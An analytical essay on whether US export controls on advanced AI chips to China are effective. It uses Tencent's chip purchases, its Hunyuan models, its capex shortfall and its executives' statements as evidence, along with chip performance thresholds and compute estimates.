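# Tencent as evidence in the debate over whether US chip controls work

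## The chip rules, Tencent's place in them, and what "working" could mean

Since October 2022, the United States has required companies to get a licence before selling advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces these chip controls. The US company Nvidia designs most of the chips at issue, which provide the computing power, or compute, that developers need to build and run AI models. Almost since the controls began, analysts have disagreed about whether they work, and both sides have used the Chinese company Tencent as evidence.

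Tencent is an internet company in Shenzhen. It owns WeChat, a messaging and payments app with more than a billion users, and one of the world's largest video-game businesses. It can afford chips, so when it buys few, lack of money is unlikely to be the reason. It develops its own AI models, the Hunyuan (or Hy) family, which outsiders can compare with American models. Its cloud business rents compute to other firms, so a chip shortage limits what it can sell. Because its shares trade in Hong Kong, its executives take questions from financial analysts on quarterly earnings calls, often about chips. DeepSeek, the Chinese AI developer best known abroad, is private and holds no such calls.

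In those answers, Tencent has both claimed a sufficient stockpile and complained of scarcity. Executives on an earnings call also have to reassure investors. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, cautioned senators against judging export controls from cursory anecdotes, without a detailed account of the market, the technology and the enforcement (Allen, 2025, *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*). Even a well-documented record of one company is open to that objection.

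In January 2025 the Pentagon put Tencent on a list of alleged Chinese military companies, a description Tencent rejects. The listing mainly restricts the Pentagon's own contracting and does not by itself stop anyone from selling Tencent chips. BIS, which decides on chip exports, has since approved large sales to the company.

### How the rules measure a chip

The October 2022 rule set one limit on a chip's processing speed and another on how fast it exchanges data with other chips. A chip needed a licence only if it reached both limits. Connection speed mattered because developers train large models on thousands of chips working together, and slow links leave chips idle while they wait for data.

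BIS measures processing speed as total processing performance (TPP). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gives the formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulate computations a chip can perform per second, in trillions. Each computation multiplies two numbers and adds a third. The industry counts this as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. Manufacturers' datasheets already count this way, so in practice TPP is the advertised speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length. A chip that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second has a TPP of 4,800, as does one that performs 600 trillion 8-bit operations. If a chip supports several bit lengths, its TPP is the highest result.

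Datasheets do contain one trap. Nvidia advertises 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second for its H100, but that figure assumes "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips some of the zeros. BIS counts the dense speed, which is half as high, about 989 trillion. For the H20, a reduced chip that Nvidia made for China, the dense figure is 148 trillion. The two results are:

- H100: 989 × 16 = 15,824
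- H20: 148 × 16 = 2,368

By this measure the H100 is 6.7 times as powerful as the H20. Nvidia's specifications for the four chips that matter most in Tencent's case show how differently it cut each one down:

| Chip | Dense 16-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | TPP | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | Chip-to-chip connection (gigabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 3.35 | 900 |
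| H800 | 989 | 15,824 | 3.35 | 400 |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 4.0 | 900 |
| H200 | 989 | 15,824 | 4.8 | 900 |

### From the H800 to the H200

The H800 exists because of the connection limit. US officials had expected Chinese buyers to fall back on the V100, a chip from 2017, and Nvidia to need years to design a substitute. Allen's *DeepSeek* explains that Nvidia already had a way to alter its chips after production, because it builds in spare circuitry to cope with manufacturing defects. It blew fuses on its A100 to slow the connections and sold the result legally as the A800. The H800 was the corresponding version of the H100, with its processing speed intact. According to Allen's sources, officials understood by December 2022 that these sales would defeat the policy, but they did not change the rule until October 2023. Nvidia's disclosed sales to China in the intervening year exceeded $9 billion.

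The October 2023 rule dropped the connection limit, so the H800's slower links no longer exempted it from needing a licence. BIS also added a measure called performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without it, a buyer could have combined many small, efficient chips that each stayed under the TPP limit.

Nvidia then designed the H20 to fall just below the new limits. A data-centre chip needs a licence if its TPP reaches 2,400 and its density reaches 1.6, or if its TPP reaches 1,600 and its density reaches 3.2. The H20 has a die of about 814 square millimetres and a density of 2.9, which is below the 3.2 threshold. Its TPP is 32 points below 2,400, a gap equivalent to two trillion operations per second.

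The H20 was nevertheless well suited to inference, one of the two main uses of AI chips, which means running a finished model each time a user asks it something. It was poor for the other main use, training, in which a developer builds a model by running a great many chips together for weeks or months. McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, explains that training needs both high TPP and high memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves on and off the chip. For inference, bandwidth often matters more. The H20 has more memory bandwidth than the H100 but less than a sixth of its processing speed.

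In April 2025 the Trump administration closed that gap by telling Nvidia that the H20 also needed a licence. That summer it agreed to grant the licences. On 8 December 2025, according to JD Supra, President Trump announced that the US would allow sales of the much stronger H200, and of AMD's comparable MI325X, in return for a 25% fee to the government.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the decision into effect on 15 January 2026. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusing such licences with case-by-case review, for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The conditions are that a seller may ship to China at most half as many units of a chip as it ships to US customers, an independent American laboratory must test each shipment, and the buyer must screen the customers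 who use the chips remotely. BIS kept the presumption of refusal for data centres that Chinese companies run outside China. Tencent therefore had a much better chance of a licence to install H200s in Shenzhen than at a site of its own in Singapore.

Chinese firms received far fewer H200 chips than the US had approved. *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reported in July that the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese firms, including Tencent, and that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, called the shipments so far trivial. In August, Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) relayed a *Financial Times* account that Tencent had received about 10,000 H200s out of an allowance of up to 100,000, and that Beijing wanted companies to keep the chips outside the mainland.

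Licence records that a House committee released in November show a larger allowance. According to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026), BIS had authorised 150,000 chips for Tencent and its subsidiaries, twice Alibaba's figure, while Tencent was on the Pentagon's list. The records cover AMD's chips as well as Nvidia's, which may partly explain why the allowance is larger. Sellers had asked to send a total of 3.4 million chips to China.

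Nvidia's licensed chip sales to China may already be over. In mid-November the company disclosed that it had stopped shipping the licensed chips after selling $2.4 billion worth in a quarter. Betz (2026) noted in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* that Nvidia had left Chinese data-centre sales out of its forecast. Reuters reported in *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) that Nvidia's interim chief executive gave no reason for the halt and did not say whether it was permanent. Nvidia announced the halt a day after the US issued a new rule that covers rented compute.

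### What "the controls work" can mean

Officials have described the purpose of the controls differently. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) cites China's military modernisation, weapons of mass destruction and surveillance, and treats advanced AI models as a means to those ends. McGuire describes a broader aim of hindering China's ability to develop or run AI models at scale. Much of the argument over Tencent arises because people are testing different claims, of which there are at least four.

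The narrowest claim is that the controls keep the best chips out of China. Whether they do depends on which year's standard defines "best". In 2022 BIS drew the line just below the A100, a chip released in 2020. The H200 has more than three times the A100's TPP, so the H200 licences gave up the aim by that standard. The aim partly survives by the standard of 2026, because the US still bars direct exports of Blackwell, Nvidia's newer line. Smuggling complicates both conclusions. Allen cites The Information's interviews with eight smuggling networks, each of which gave evidence of H100 deals worth more than $100 million.

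A more ambitious claim is that the controls slow the training of leading Chinese models. The natural measure is how far these models lag behind American ones. Allen judged DeepSeek's models of January 2025 comparable to the best American ones of the previous summer, a lag of roughly half a year. But a short lag does not prove that the controls had no effect, since a company can make up for worse chips by spending more or using more efficient methods. DeepSeek's chief executive has said that the restrictions force Chinese companies to use two to four times the computing power for the same result. The compute used in the largest training runs has also grown quickly, by McGuire's estimate 4.2 times a year since 2018. If that pace holds, a stock of chips just large enough to train a leading model today would supply about one eighteenth of the compute needed two years later.

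Controls could also work by limiting how many people Chinese companies can serve. A company may have enough chips to train a strong model but too few to offer it to everyone who wants it. This matters more for Tencent than for most developers because it has to serve WeChat's many users as well as its cloud customers. Wang Qi, a vice-president in the cloud business, said in May 2025 that limited computing resources were "the most severe problem", and expected tighter controls to widen the gap with the US in the short term. Wang was referring to the gap in AI adoption, which is separate from the quality of Tencent's models.

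Analysts often look for a shortage of this kind in capital expenditure (capex), the money a company spends on long-lived assets, which at Tencent are largely servers, chips and data centres. McGuire reports that American cloud companies were investing seven times as much in AI data centres as their Chinese competitors, including Tencent, and attributes the gap to the Chinese firms' lack of chips. Capex is at best a rough guide, because it can fall when chips are unavailable or when managers doubt the demand, and companies usually record rented compute as an operating cost instead. Tencent's capex fell short of its plans in 2025 and surged in 2026, but the figures alone don't show why.

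The broadest claim is that the controls preserve an American lead with acceptable downsides. Rick Crawford and Brian Mast, who chair two House committees, said in the House Intelligence Committee's *Chairmen Crawford, Mast Statement on Joint Briefing on Tech Competition with China* (2026) that the controls had strengthened the US advantage, and they wanted loopholes closed. Kessler defended the H200 sales in a press release from the Bureau of Industry and Security, arguing that they would strengthen the American technology ecosystem. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, went further and argued that conceding the Chinese market was a disservice to the country, as quoted in Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). McGuire replies that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make itself until 2028 or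 2029. If he is right, large sales would reduce the lead that Kessler and Huang hope to protect.

One drawback of the controls is that they give China an incentive to make its own chips. Tencent's chairman, Pony Ma, saw the need for this as early as May 2018, after the US had acted against the Chinese telecoms company ZTE. He said that however advanced Tencent's mobile payments were, it could not compete properly without microchips and operating systems. Allen accepts that American pressure increased China's desire for self-reliance but denies that desire alone speeds up production. That seems right, so a Tencent order for Chinese chips is weak evidence until we know how well the chips perform and how many the factories can supply.

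About 10,000 H200s reached Tencent in the summer of 2026, and whether that means the controls failed depends on what they are supposed to do. By their original standard they failed, because Tencent legally obtained chips well above the 2022 threshold. But if the goal is to slow the training of leading models, the same delivery could be cited as evidence that the controls work, because it was small. McGuire put the largest data centre operating in late 2025, xAI's Colossus in Memphis, at the equivalent of about 275,000 H200s, and Tencent's batch is less than 4% of that. It is hard to say how much the US controls were responsible, since Beijing was also restricting imports.

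## The case that the controls fail: Tencent's stockpile and its efficient models

People who think the controls fail can point to Tencent's account of its supplies. In November 2023, a month after the US stopped sales of the H800, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told analysts that the company had enough of them to develop at least a few more generations of Hunyuan. On an earnings call in May 2025, a month after H20 sales also stopped, Lau described a "pretty strong stockpile". On that call and the next one, in August, Tencent's executives added that they were getting good training results from smaller clusters of chips, and that better software could effectively double their inference capacity.

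Tencent may show that a company can get around chip controls by buying chips early and using them more efficiently. If so, the controls would cost Tencent money and take up its engineers' time without stopping it from building good models.

### What Tencent bought

The best-known estimate comes from Omdia, a technology research firm, and covers purchases of Hopper chips, the Nvidia family that includes the H100, H800 and H20. Omdia estimated that Tencent and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, each bought about 230,000 in 2024 (Fortune, 2024). Only Microsoft bought more, with 485,000, while Meta bought about 224,000. These figures suggest that the controls did not stop Tencent from buying Nvidia chips in large numbers.

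But the count includes H20s, as TechRadar's *Chinese cloud giants bought more of Nvidia's flagship AI chips* pointed out. In 2024 the H20 was the only Hopper chip Nvidia could sell to China without a licence. If all 230,000 were H20s, their combined TPP equalled that of about 34,000 H100s, less than a sixth of what Meta bought, while their combined memory bandwidth equalled that of about 275,000 H100s. The purchase therefore gave Tencent rather little capacity for training but a great deal for inference.

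No comparable count seems to exist for 2025. TrendForce, a market research firm, relayed a report that Tencent had placed an H20 order worth billions of yuan, large enough to cause a short-term shortage. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, wrote in April 2025 that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had together ordered at least $16 billion of H20s, or about 1.3 million chips. It called this more than six times the size of xAI's Colossus, a comparison based on the number of chips. Measured by TPP, the orders equaled about 200,000 H100s, roughly what Colossus then held.

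Tencent may have received much less than it ordered. The US licence requirement interrupted H20 sales that April, and in August Chinese regulators told Tencent and others to suspend purchases, according to Liu (2025) in *China Demands Companies to Halt Nvidia Chip Orders Over Security Concerns*. Liu also reported, in *China Is Slowly but Surely Breaking Free From Nvidia*, that ByteDance was the largest Chinese buyer that year, citing three people who knew about ByteDance's purchases.

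### The argument from Tencent's code

The fullest case against the controls based on Tencent dates from November 2024, when Nvidia could still sell the H20 freely to China. In *Whack-a-Chip*, Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024) argued that Tencent had trained a state-of-the-art model on chips the rules allowed, and that controls on hardware were therefore futile. A few months later, many commentators drew the same conclusion from DeepSeek's efficiency, according to Allen's testimony to a House committee.

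The model was Hunyuan-Large, which Tencent had just released for anyone to download, along with some training scripts. Gupta and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, tried to identify the chips from those scripts by elimination. The scripts use a communication library that runs only on Nvidia hardware, which rules out AMD. They use a 16-bit number format, bfloat16, that Nvidia's chips have supported only since the A100 generation. They also switch on a feature that lets chips read one another's memory directly, and Nvidia reserves this feature for data-centre chips.

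Gupta and colleagues acknowledged that the code could not distinguish an A100 from an H100 or an H20. They identified the chip as an H20 from Tencent's README, the instructions that accompany the code.

They credited software with making up for the weaker H20 chip. Hunyuan-Large is a "mixture of experts", a model divided into blocks, only a few of which are used at a time. It has 389 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Each piece of text passes through one shared block and one of 16 specialised ones, so only 52 billion parameters are active. Calculating partly in 16-bit instead of 32-bit numbers can make training up to 2.5 times as fast on an A100. Microsoft's DeepSpeed library splits a model across many chips so that none has to hold all of it. The H20 has an advantage here because it has 96 gigabytes of memory, compared with the H100's usual 80.

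These gains are real, but American developers have them too. Gupta and colleagues describe bfloat16 as the de facto standard. A technique that doubles what Tencent gets from an H20 will usually do something similar for a competitor with H100s, so the gap between them stays about the same. Efficiency is a good argument against controls meant to keep China below a fixed level of capability, but a much weaker one against controls meant to preserve a lead.

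The case is stronger for inference, where Tencent published some numbers. Tencent (2024) reported in the README that storing the model's numbers in 8 bits instead of 16 halved memory use and raised throughput by 70%. Its engineers also cut the working memory the model keeps for each conversation by nearly 95% compared with a standard design. These savings make the later claim about doubling inference capacity seem believable, though a company can make each of them only once.

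*Whack-a-Chip* also offered evidence that Tencent used restricted chips. Tencent's image generator HunyuanDiT ran on A100s, but Tencent could have bought those legally before October 2022. A video-game generator called GameGen-X used eight H100s, which are harder to explain as early purchases. The GameGen-X paper did not mention Tencent, although the same team had apparently worked on an earlier version under Tencent's name. Eight chips fill one server, which the team might have rented.

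Gupta and colleagues recommended that Washington move away from broad hardware controls. They wanted the government to identify the uses of AI that endanger public safety, set regularly updated benchmarks for them, and compare Chinese models with the best results. Government researchers would also train models on restricted hardware to learn how far a foreign developer could get. These measures would give officials better information about China's progress but would not slow it.

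### Did Tencent train Hunyuan-Large on H20s?

Under "Hardware Requirements" in the model's README, Tencent wrote "Tested on H20", followed by the number of chips needed for fine-tuning, which means adjusting a finished model with a little extra training. Full fine-tuning takes at least 32 chips, and training only a small add-on takes at least eight. The README does not name the chips used for pre-training, the main stage, which consumes nearly all the compute. *Whack-a-Chip* claims more than Tencent wrote when it says the README explicitly states that Tencent trained the model on H20s.

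Tencent's model card, the description published with the download, doesn't list the training hardware. Neither does the account of pre-training in *Hunyuan-Large*, the technical report by Sun, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024). The scripts have the same limitation as the README, because Tencent released them for outside developers to fine-tune the model. The DeepSpeed settings that Gupta and colleagues found may therefore describe the fine-tuning setup rather than the system Tencent used for the main training run.

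The Institute for Progress noticed that the instructions covered only fine-tuning, but it still treated H20 training as likely, partly because an "independent analysis" had confirmed it. That analysis was probably *Whack-a-Chip*, in which case the confirmation comes from the same line of the README.

H800s are at least as plausible as H20s. Tencent had a stock of H800s by November 2023, and the README lists both chips as suitable for running the model. Tencent may have used both.

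The paper's figure for the H20's performance is also wrong, because it is much too high for training and too low for inference. Gupta and colleagues put it at three-quarters of the H100's, citing an article on the hardware site Wccftech whose headline gives a 28% reduction. In the dense 16-bit calculations that dominate training, the H20 runs at 15% of the H100's speed. In inference it can be more than 20% faster than the H100, according to Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023) in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions*.

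### How many chips the model needed

The technical report contains enough to estimate what training on H20s would have cost. Sun and colleagues give a formula for the compute, C, that a model of this type needs:

C ≈ 9.59 × N × D + 2.3 × 10⁸ × D

N is the number of active parameters, 52 billion, and D is the number of tokens (short pieces of text) in the training data, 7 trillion. The result is about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations. A simpler rule of thumb, 6 × N × D, gives 2.2 × 10²⁴, but the choice of formula does not affect the comparison between chips.

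Dividing C by a chip's actual speed gives the time one chip would need. Chips spend much of a training run waiting for data, so their actual speed is well below the advertised peak. The table assumes both chips reach 40% of that peak.

| | H20 | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Peak dense 16-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | 148 | 989 |
| Speed at 40% utilisation | 59 | 396 |
| Chip-hours for Hunyuan-Large | 16.4 million | 2.5 million |
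| Days on 10,000 chips | 68 | 10 |
| Days on 2,700 chips | 253 | 38 |

At equal utilisation, the H20 needs 6.7 times as many chip-hours as the H100. But the H20's utilisation may be higher, because it has a lot of memory bandwidth for its computing speed and should spend less time waiting for data. If it reached 60% while the H100 stayed at 40%, it would need about 4.5 times as many chip-hours.

Tencent could have afforded even the full penalty. Ten thousand H20s would be about 4% of the Hopper chips that Omdia estimates Tencent bought in 2024, and would cost $120 million at the Institute for Progress's price of $12,000 each. Training Hunyuan-Large would have been easier still on Tencent's older H800s, which calculate as fast as H100s. DeepSeek trained V3, a model of similar size, on 2,048 H800s in less than two months. By this estimate, the same number of H800s would have trained Hunyuan-Large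 in about 50 days.

So the main conclusion of *Whack-a-Chip* holds despite the misreading of the README. Whichever of the two chips Tencent used, it could train Hunyuan-Large on hardware that Nvidia had sold legally. In Tencent's tests, the model also beat Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, which has almost eight times as many active parameters, on most of the benchmarks reported for both. But Tencent compared it only with other openly downloadable models, and the training run was feasible partly because it was small. A run ten times as large would have taken 10,000 H20s almost two years.

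The H20s were sold legally, but a separate US rule bars exports of such chips for use in a Chinese "supercomputer", defined as a system that reaches 200 petaflops (200,000 trillion operations per second) in 32-bit calculations within 41,600 cubic feet. About 2,700 H20s reach that speed, and the Institute for Progress estimates that they would fit easily in the space. It calculated that Tencent would have needed four to nine months to train Hunyuan-Large on fewer chips than that, and concluded that Tencent had probably built a larger cluster in breach of the rule. That suspicion is reasonable if Tencent used H20s for the main training run, but its documents do not show that it did.

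### Chips designed to fit the rules

SemiAnalysis, a research firm with a widely read chip newsletter, supplied much of the technical case against the early controls. Its freely available articles on the subject discuss the chips Tencent bought but barely mention Tencent itself. The September 2023 article, subtitled "US Sanctions Have Failed", names Tencent once, in a list of Chinese firms designing their own AI chips.

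*China AI & Semiconductors Rise* (Patel, Ahmad and Xie, 2023) called the A800 and H800 effectively as capable as the A100 and H100. It argued that most ways of dividing up a training run did not need faster links than these chips had. In the largest H100 systems, each chip exchanged only 50 gigabytes per second with chips outside its own server. If that argument was right, the 2022 rule restricted a feature that Chinese developers could largely do without, and Tencent's H800s were almost as useful as H100s.

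BIS closed that gap in October 2023. A week later, *Wafer Wars* (Patel, Xie and colleagues, 2023) concluded that Nvidia could not design another chip for China. Sixteen days after that, SemiAnalysis published the H20's specifications and admitted its surprise. This episode is some of the best evidence for the pessimists, because specialists who had studied the rule closely thought it ruled out another chip, and Nvidia had product samples within weeks.

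Gupta and colleagues think this will keep happening because the Chinese market is too valuable for chipmakers to give up. They expect that wherever BIS sets the limit, a chipmaker will sell a chip just below it, and Chinese engineers will learn to use that chip well.

The reply is that legal sales of a useful chip show that the threshold was loose, not that a stricter one would fail. Each redesign made the chips less useful to Chinese buyers, and the second, which cut processing speed, did so far more than the first. The H20 remained attractive because BIS had not limited memory bandwidth, an omission it could correct. The Institute for Progress used the same evidence about Tencent as *Whack-a-Chip* but recommended the opposite policy, which was to stop the H20 shipments and then control inference chips, for instance by limiting memory bandwidth. The US stopped the shipments within days,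 but only for a few months. Memory bandwidth is now one of the two limits in the licensing policy of January 2026.

I find the reply convincing about the H20 and less so about the process.

A regulator can fix any particular gap, but BIS took ten months to act on the H800 after officials understood the problem, and about eighteen months to act on the H20.

### Late rules and the life of a stockpile

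Those delays explain much of Tencent's stockpile. The H800 was on sale for nearly seven months before the US blocked it, by the Institute for Progress's count, and the chips Lau described in November 2023 came from that period. Leaks make the problem worse because they let buyers order ahead of a rule. The think tank's clearest example is the controls on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory packaged with AI chips. The plans leaked almost six months before BIS issued the controls in December 2024, and Huawei stockpiled a year's supply.

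Even a short delay before a control takes effect can matter. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, estimated that Samsung sent China 7 million stacks of this memory in the single month between the announcement and the deadline, out of 11.4 million in all. By then SemiAnalysis had changed its view of the controls, and the same article concludes that they were working, because China would soon run out of its stored foreign memory.

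The H20 orders of early 2025 may be another case. Gupta and colleagues had predicted that talk of restricting the chip would increase stockpiling. But Chinese companies also wanted H20s to run DeepSeek's newly popular models, so fear of a ban was probably not the only motive.

How long a stockpile lasts depends on what its owner is trying to keep up with. If a company holds S times the compute needed for a leading training run today, and that requirement keeps growing at McGuire's rate of 4.2-fold a year, the stockpile lasts ln(S) / ln(4.2) years. Each tenfold increase in the stockpile adds only about 19 months, so a company with ten times what it needs today has about 19 months, and one with a hundred times has a little over three years.

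If Tencent's training runs had grown at this rate after Hunyuan-Large's release in November 2024, they would have been ten times as large by June 2026. A run of that size would take 68 days on 100,000 H20s, which is less than half of Omdia's figure for 2024. Tencent could have managed it, but only by taking those chips away from users. The next tenfold increase, due around the start of 2028, would require a million H20s for the same length of time.

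Competitors have meanwhile kept buying. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that Nvidia shipped almost three times as much compute in 2025 as in 2024. It puts all of Nvidia's official sales to China since 2022 at the equivalent of about 400,000 H100s, while xAI alone had about 550,000 at its two Memphis sites by the end of 2025. Smuggling could raise the Chinese total considerably, since Epoch AI's estimate of the compute smuggled in 2024 and 2025 ranges from 300,000 to 1.6 million H100 equivalents.

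Efficiency gains make a stockpile of chips last longer, and a company willing to trail the leaders can extend it further by copying methods that others have already discovered. Lau's claim that Tencent has enough chips for several more generations of models could therefore be true, since Tencent decides how large each generation of Hunyuan is and can size it to fit the chips it has.

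## The case that the controls bind: Tencent's missed spending target and rationed chips

In May 2025, the same month Lau described the company's chip stockpile as strong, Wang Qi of Tencent's cloud business complained that graphics cards were scarce. People who think the controls bind rely on complaints like Wang's to argue that Chinese companies want far more compute than they can get, and that the shortage limits what they can build and sell. Tencent's 2025 accounts are one way to check this, because the company set a spending target in March, missed it, and blamed the supply of chips.

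### Complaints from executives

In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Allen paired Wang's complaint with one from DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, who said in July 2024 that money was never the company's problem and that bans on advanced chips were. Allen called the gap in computing resources almost certainly the largest single American advantage over China, and argued that without the controls China might well have built the first cluster of a million AI chips.

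In the same testimony, Allen warned senators about cursory anecdotes, and two remarks by executives are not much more than that. Wang's remark carries some extra weight because a cloud company has little to gain from telling customers it is short of computing power.

In *AI and the American Dream*, Feith (2026), a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute think tank in Washington, told the Senate Banking Committee that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent, DeepSeek and other firms had publicly described limited access to chips as the major constraint on their ambitions. Feith drew on a collection of Chinese companies' statements compiled by the researcher Konstantin Pilz, and took such complaints, together with the effort Chinese firms put into smuggling, as signs that the policy is "biting".

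Smuggling suggests that the controls bind, since companies would have little reason to pay smugglers if they could buy enough good chips legally, but it also eases the shortage. Feith cites an estimate that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's AI compute by the end of 2025.

### Why Chinese chips don't fill the gap

How much the controls hurt Tencent depends on whether it can replace missing Nvidia chips with Chinese ones. McGuire argues that it can't, because China makes too few chips and they are too weak. The US and its allies also restrict sales of chipmaking machines, which has kept China's leading manufacturer, SMIC, at roughly the level of technology that Nvidia last used in 2020, for the A100.

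McGuire's central estimate is that Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, would make 400,000 of its best chip, the Ascend 910C, in 2025. DeepSeek's researchers found that a 910C has about 60% of the performance of an H100. On those figures, Huawei's whole output for the year was equivalent to about 240,000 H100s, little more than Meta had bought in 2024. Tencent had to compete for that output with every other Chinese buyer.

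McGuire then doubled the production estimate to test the conclusion. Even then, Huawei would make only about 5% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2025, falling to 2% in 2027. These totals leave out smaller Chinese designers such as Cambricon, but McGuire calculated that Cambricon would add only about 12% to Huawei's figure.

Part of the forecast was about the chips Huawei planned for 2026, which would have a lower TPP than the 910C, according to Huawei's published specifications. In June 2026 Feith wrote that one of them, the Ascend 950PR, had been on sale for three months and still lagged behind the H100, a chip from 2022.

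McGuire mentions Tencent only as one of four large Chinese buyers, alongside Alibaba, Baidu and ByteDance. In one scenario, the four split three million H200s equally in 2026. Tencent would get 750,000, enough for a data centre almost three times as powerful as Colossus. By summer 2026 Tencent had received roughly 10,000, little more than 1% of that share.

McGuire cites the same four companies in arguing that a lack of chips keeps Chinese investment in data centres low. Goldman Sachs expected the sevenfold American lead to become ninefold by 2027, while Chinese spending stayed roughly flat. Weak demand could have the same effect, so McGuire's argument depends on evidence of what the companies had meant to buy, and Tencent supplied some of it.

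### The target and the spending

In March 2025 Lau said capex would rise from 12% of revenue in 2024 to the "low teens" (RTÉ, 2025). At the time, Nvidia could still sell H20s to China without a licence.

The table uses quarterly results from Tencent (2025) and full-year figures from Tencent's *Announcement of the Annual Results for the Year Ended 31 December 2025* (2026). Half-year 2024 revenue comes from Tencent's *Interim Report 2024* (2024), and third-quarter 2024 capex comes from GMT8 Press' *Tencent said this year's capital expenditure may be lower than previously expected* (2025). The remaining quarterly figures are calculated by subtraction.

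| Period | Capex (billion yuan) | Revenue (billion yuan) | Capex as share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2024 | 14.4 | 159.5 | 9.0% |
| Q2 2024 | 8.7 | 161.1 | 5.4% |
| Q3 2024 | 17.1 | 167.2 | 10.2% |
| Q4 2024 | 36.6 | 172.4 | 21.2% |
| **2024** | **76.8** | **660.3** | **11.6%** |
| Q1 2025 | 27.5 | 180.0 | 15.3% |
| Q2 2025 | 19.1 | 184.5 | 10.4% |
| Q3 2025 | 13.0 | 192.9 | 6.7% |
| Q4 2025 | 19.6 | 194.4 | 10.1% |
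| **2025** | **79.2** | **751.8** | **10.5%** |

Tencent spent a smaller share of its revenue than it had promised. If "low teens" meant 13%, the company spent 18.5 billion yuan (about $2.6 billion) less than planned. The shortfall would be 11 billion yuan at 12% and 26 billion at 14%. At $12,000 each, 18.5 billion yuan could have bought about 217,000 H20s, close to Omdia's estimate of Tencent's Hopper purchases in 2024.

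Almost all the shortfall came in the second half of the year. Capex was 12.8% of revenue in the first half, close to the target, and 8.4% in the second.

Tencent had also bought heavily before the US stopped H20 sales in April 2025, spending 64 billion yuan in the preceding six months, compared with 52 billion in the following nine. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* (2025) attributes much of DeepSeek's success to the H800s that Nvidia sold legally before October 2023. On this view, a buyer can do well for a year or two after a rule takes effect before running short. Tencent's spending fits that pattern, but how far it missed its spending target depends on which months are counted. Over the twelve months to September 2025, which include the large purchases of late 2024, capex was 13.2% of revenue.

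### Enough chips for itself, too few for customers

Tencent lowered its spending target on an earnings call on 13 November 2025, though it still expected to spend more than in 2024. An analyst asked whether this reflected the availability of AI chips, a change of strategy, or lower expectations of AI use. In the transcript (Tencent, 2025), management attributes the cut to chip availability and rules out the other two explanations. *Tencent blames chip supply for lower AI spending* (2025), by Trivium China, a consultancy that follows Chinese policy, treated the fall in capex as a sign of lower investment in AI infrastructure.

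Lau also said that Tencent's cloud revenue would be growing faster without the chip shortage, according to DealStreetAsia's *China's Tencent says chip shortage curbs cloud growth despite strong Q3 results* (2025), a Reuters story. Yet he told another analyst on the same call, who had suggested that Tencent might be investing too little, that the company had enough chips for its own use, according to Sun's *Tencent Says It Has Sufficient GPUs for HunYuan Model Despite Chip Shortage*.

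Both statements can be true because Tencent serves its own products first and rents out what remains. Suppose that it can do 100 units of computing work a day, that its games, advertising and models need 80, and that cloud customers want 40. Its own teams have enough, while customers get the remaining 20, half of what they want. If supply then falls by 10%, the teams still get 80 and the customers get only 10.

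This order of priority also explains how the two statements from May 2025 could both be true. Lau was speaking for the whole company, while Wang worked in the unit that would run short first.

Tencent did not say how much cloud revenue it lost. The closest published figure is for business services, which combine the cloud with fees from online shops. Their revenue grew by between 13% and 19% in the third quarter and by 22% in the fourth. Tencent credited the fourth-quarter growth to cloud demand, including demand for AI services. The shortage may have limited growth, but it did not stop growth from speeding up.

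Morningstar, an investment research firm, however, thought the November results should ease fears that American restrictions would derail Tencent's AI plans, because advertising revenue had grown by 21%, helped by a better AI model for choosing ads. That is a fair reading of the advertising business, which had high priority when Tencent allocated its chips. It does not contradict Lau's remark about the cloud, since the controls may limit how many outside customers Tencent can serve while leaving its most profitable uses of AI almost untouched.

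### Other reasons for the drop

Accounting explains part of the third-quarter fall. Tencent booked 13 billion yuan of capex that quarter but paid out about 20 billion, because it records servers before it pays for them and usually has 60 days to pay. Payments fell less sharply, from 23 billion yuan in the first quarter to 20 billion in the third, and recovered to 22.4 billion in the fourth. But even 20 billion was only about 10% of third-quarter revenue, so Tencent would still have missed its target.

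Tencent's balance sheet is another reason not to equate low capex with idle data centres. The book value of its property, plant and equipment, which includes servers, rose by 87% during 2025, from 80 billion to 150 billion yuan. Its long-term prepayments and deposits fell by 18 billion yuan that year, so Tencent may have paid for some of the new equipment in 2024.

More efficient software could have reduced the number of chips Tencent needed. This would help explain why its own teams had enough chips, but not why its cloud customers did not. If efficiency had freed many chips, Tencent could have rented them out, since Lau said it had customers for more.

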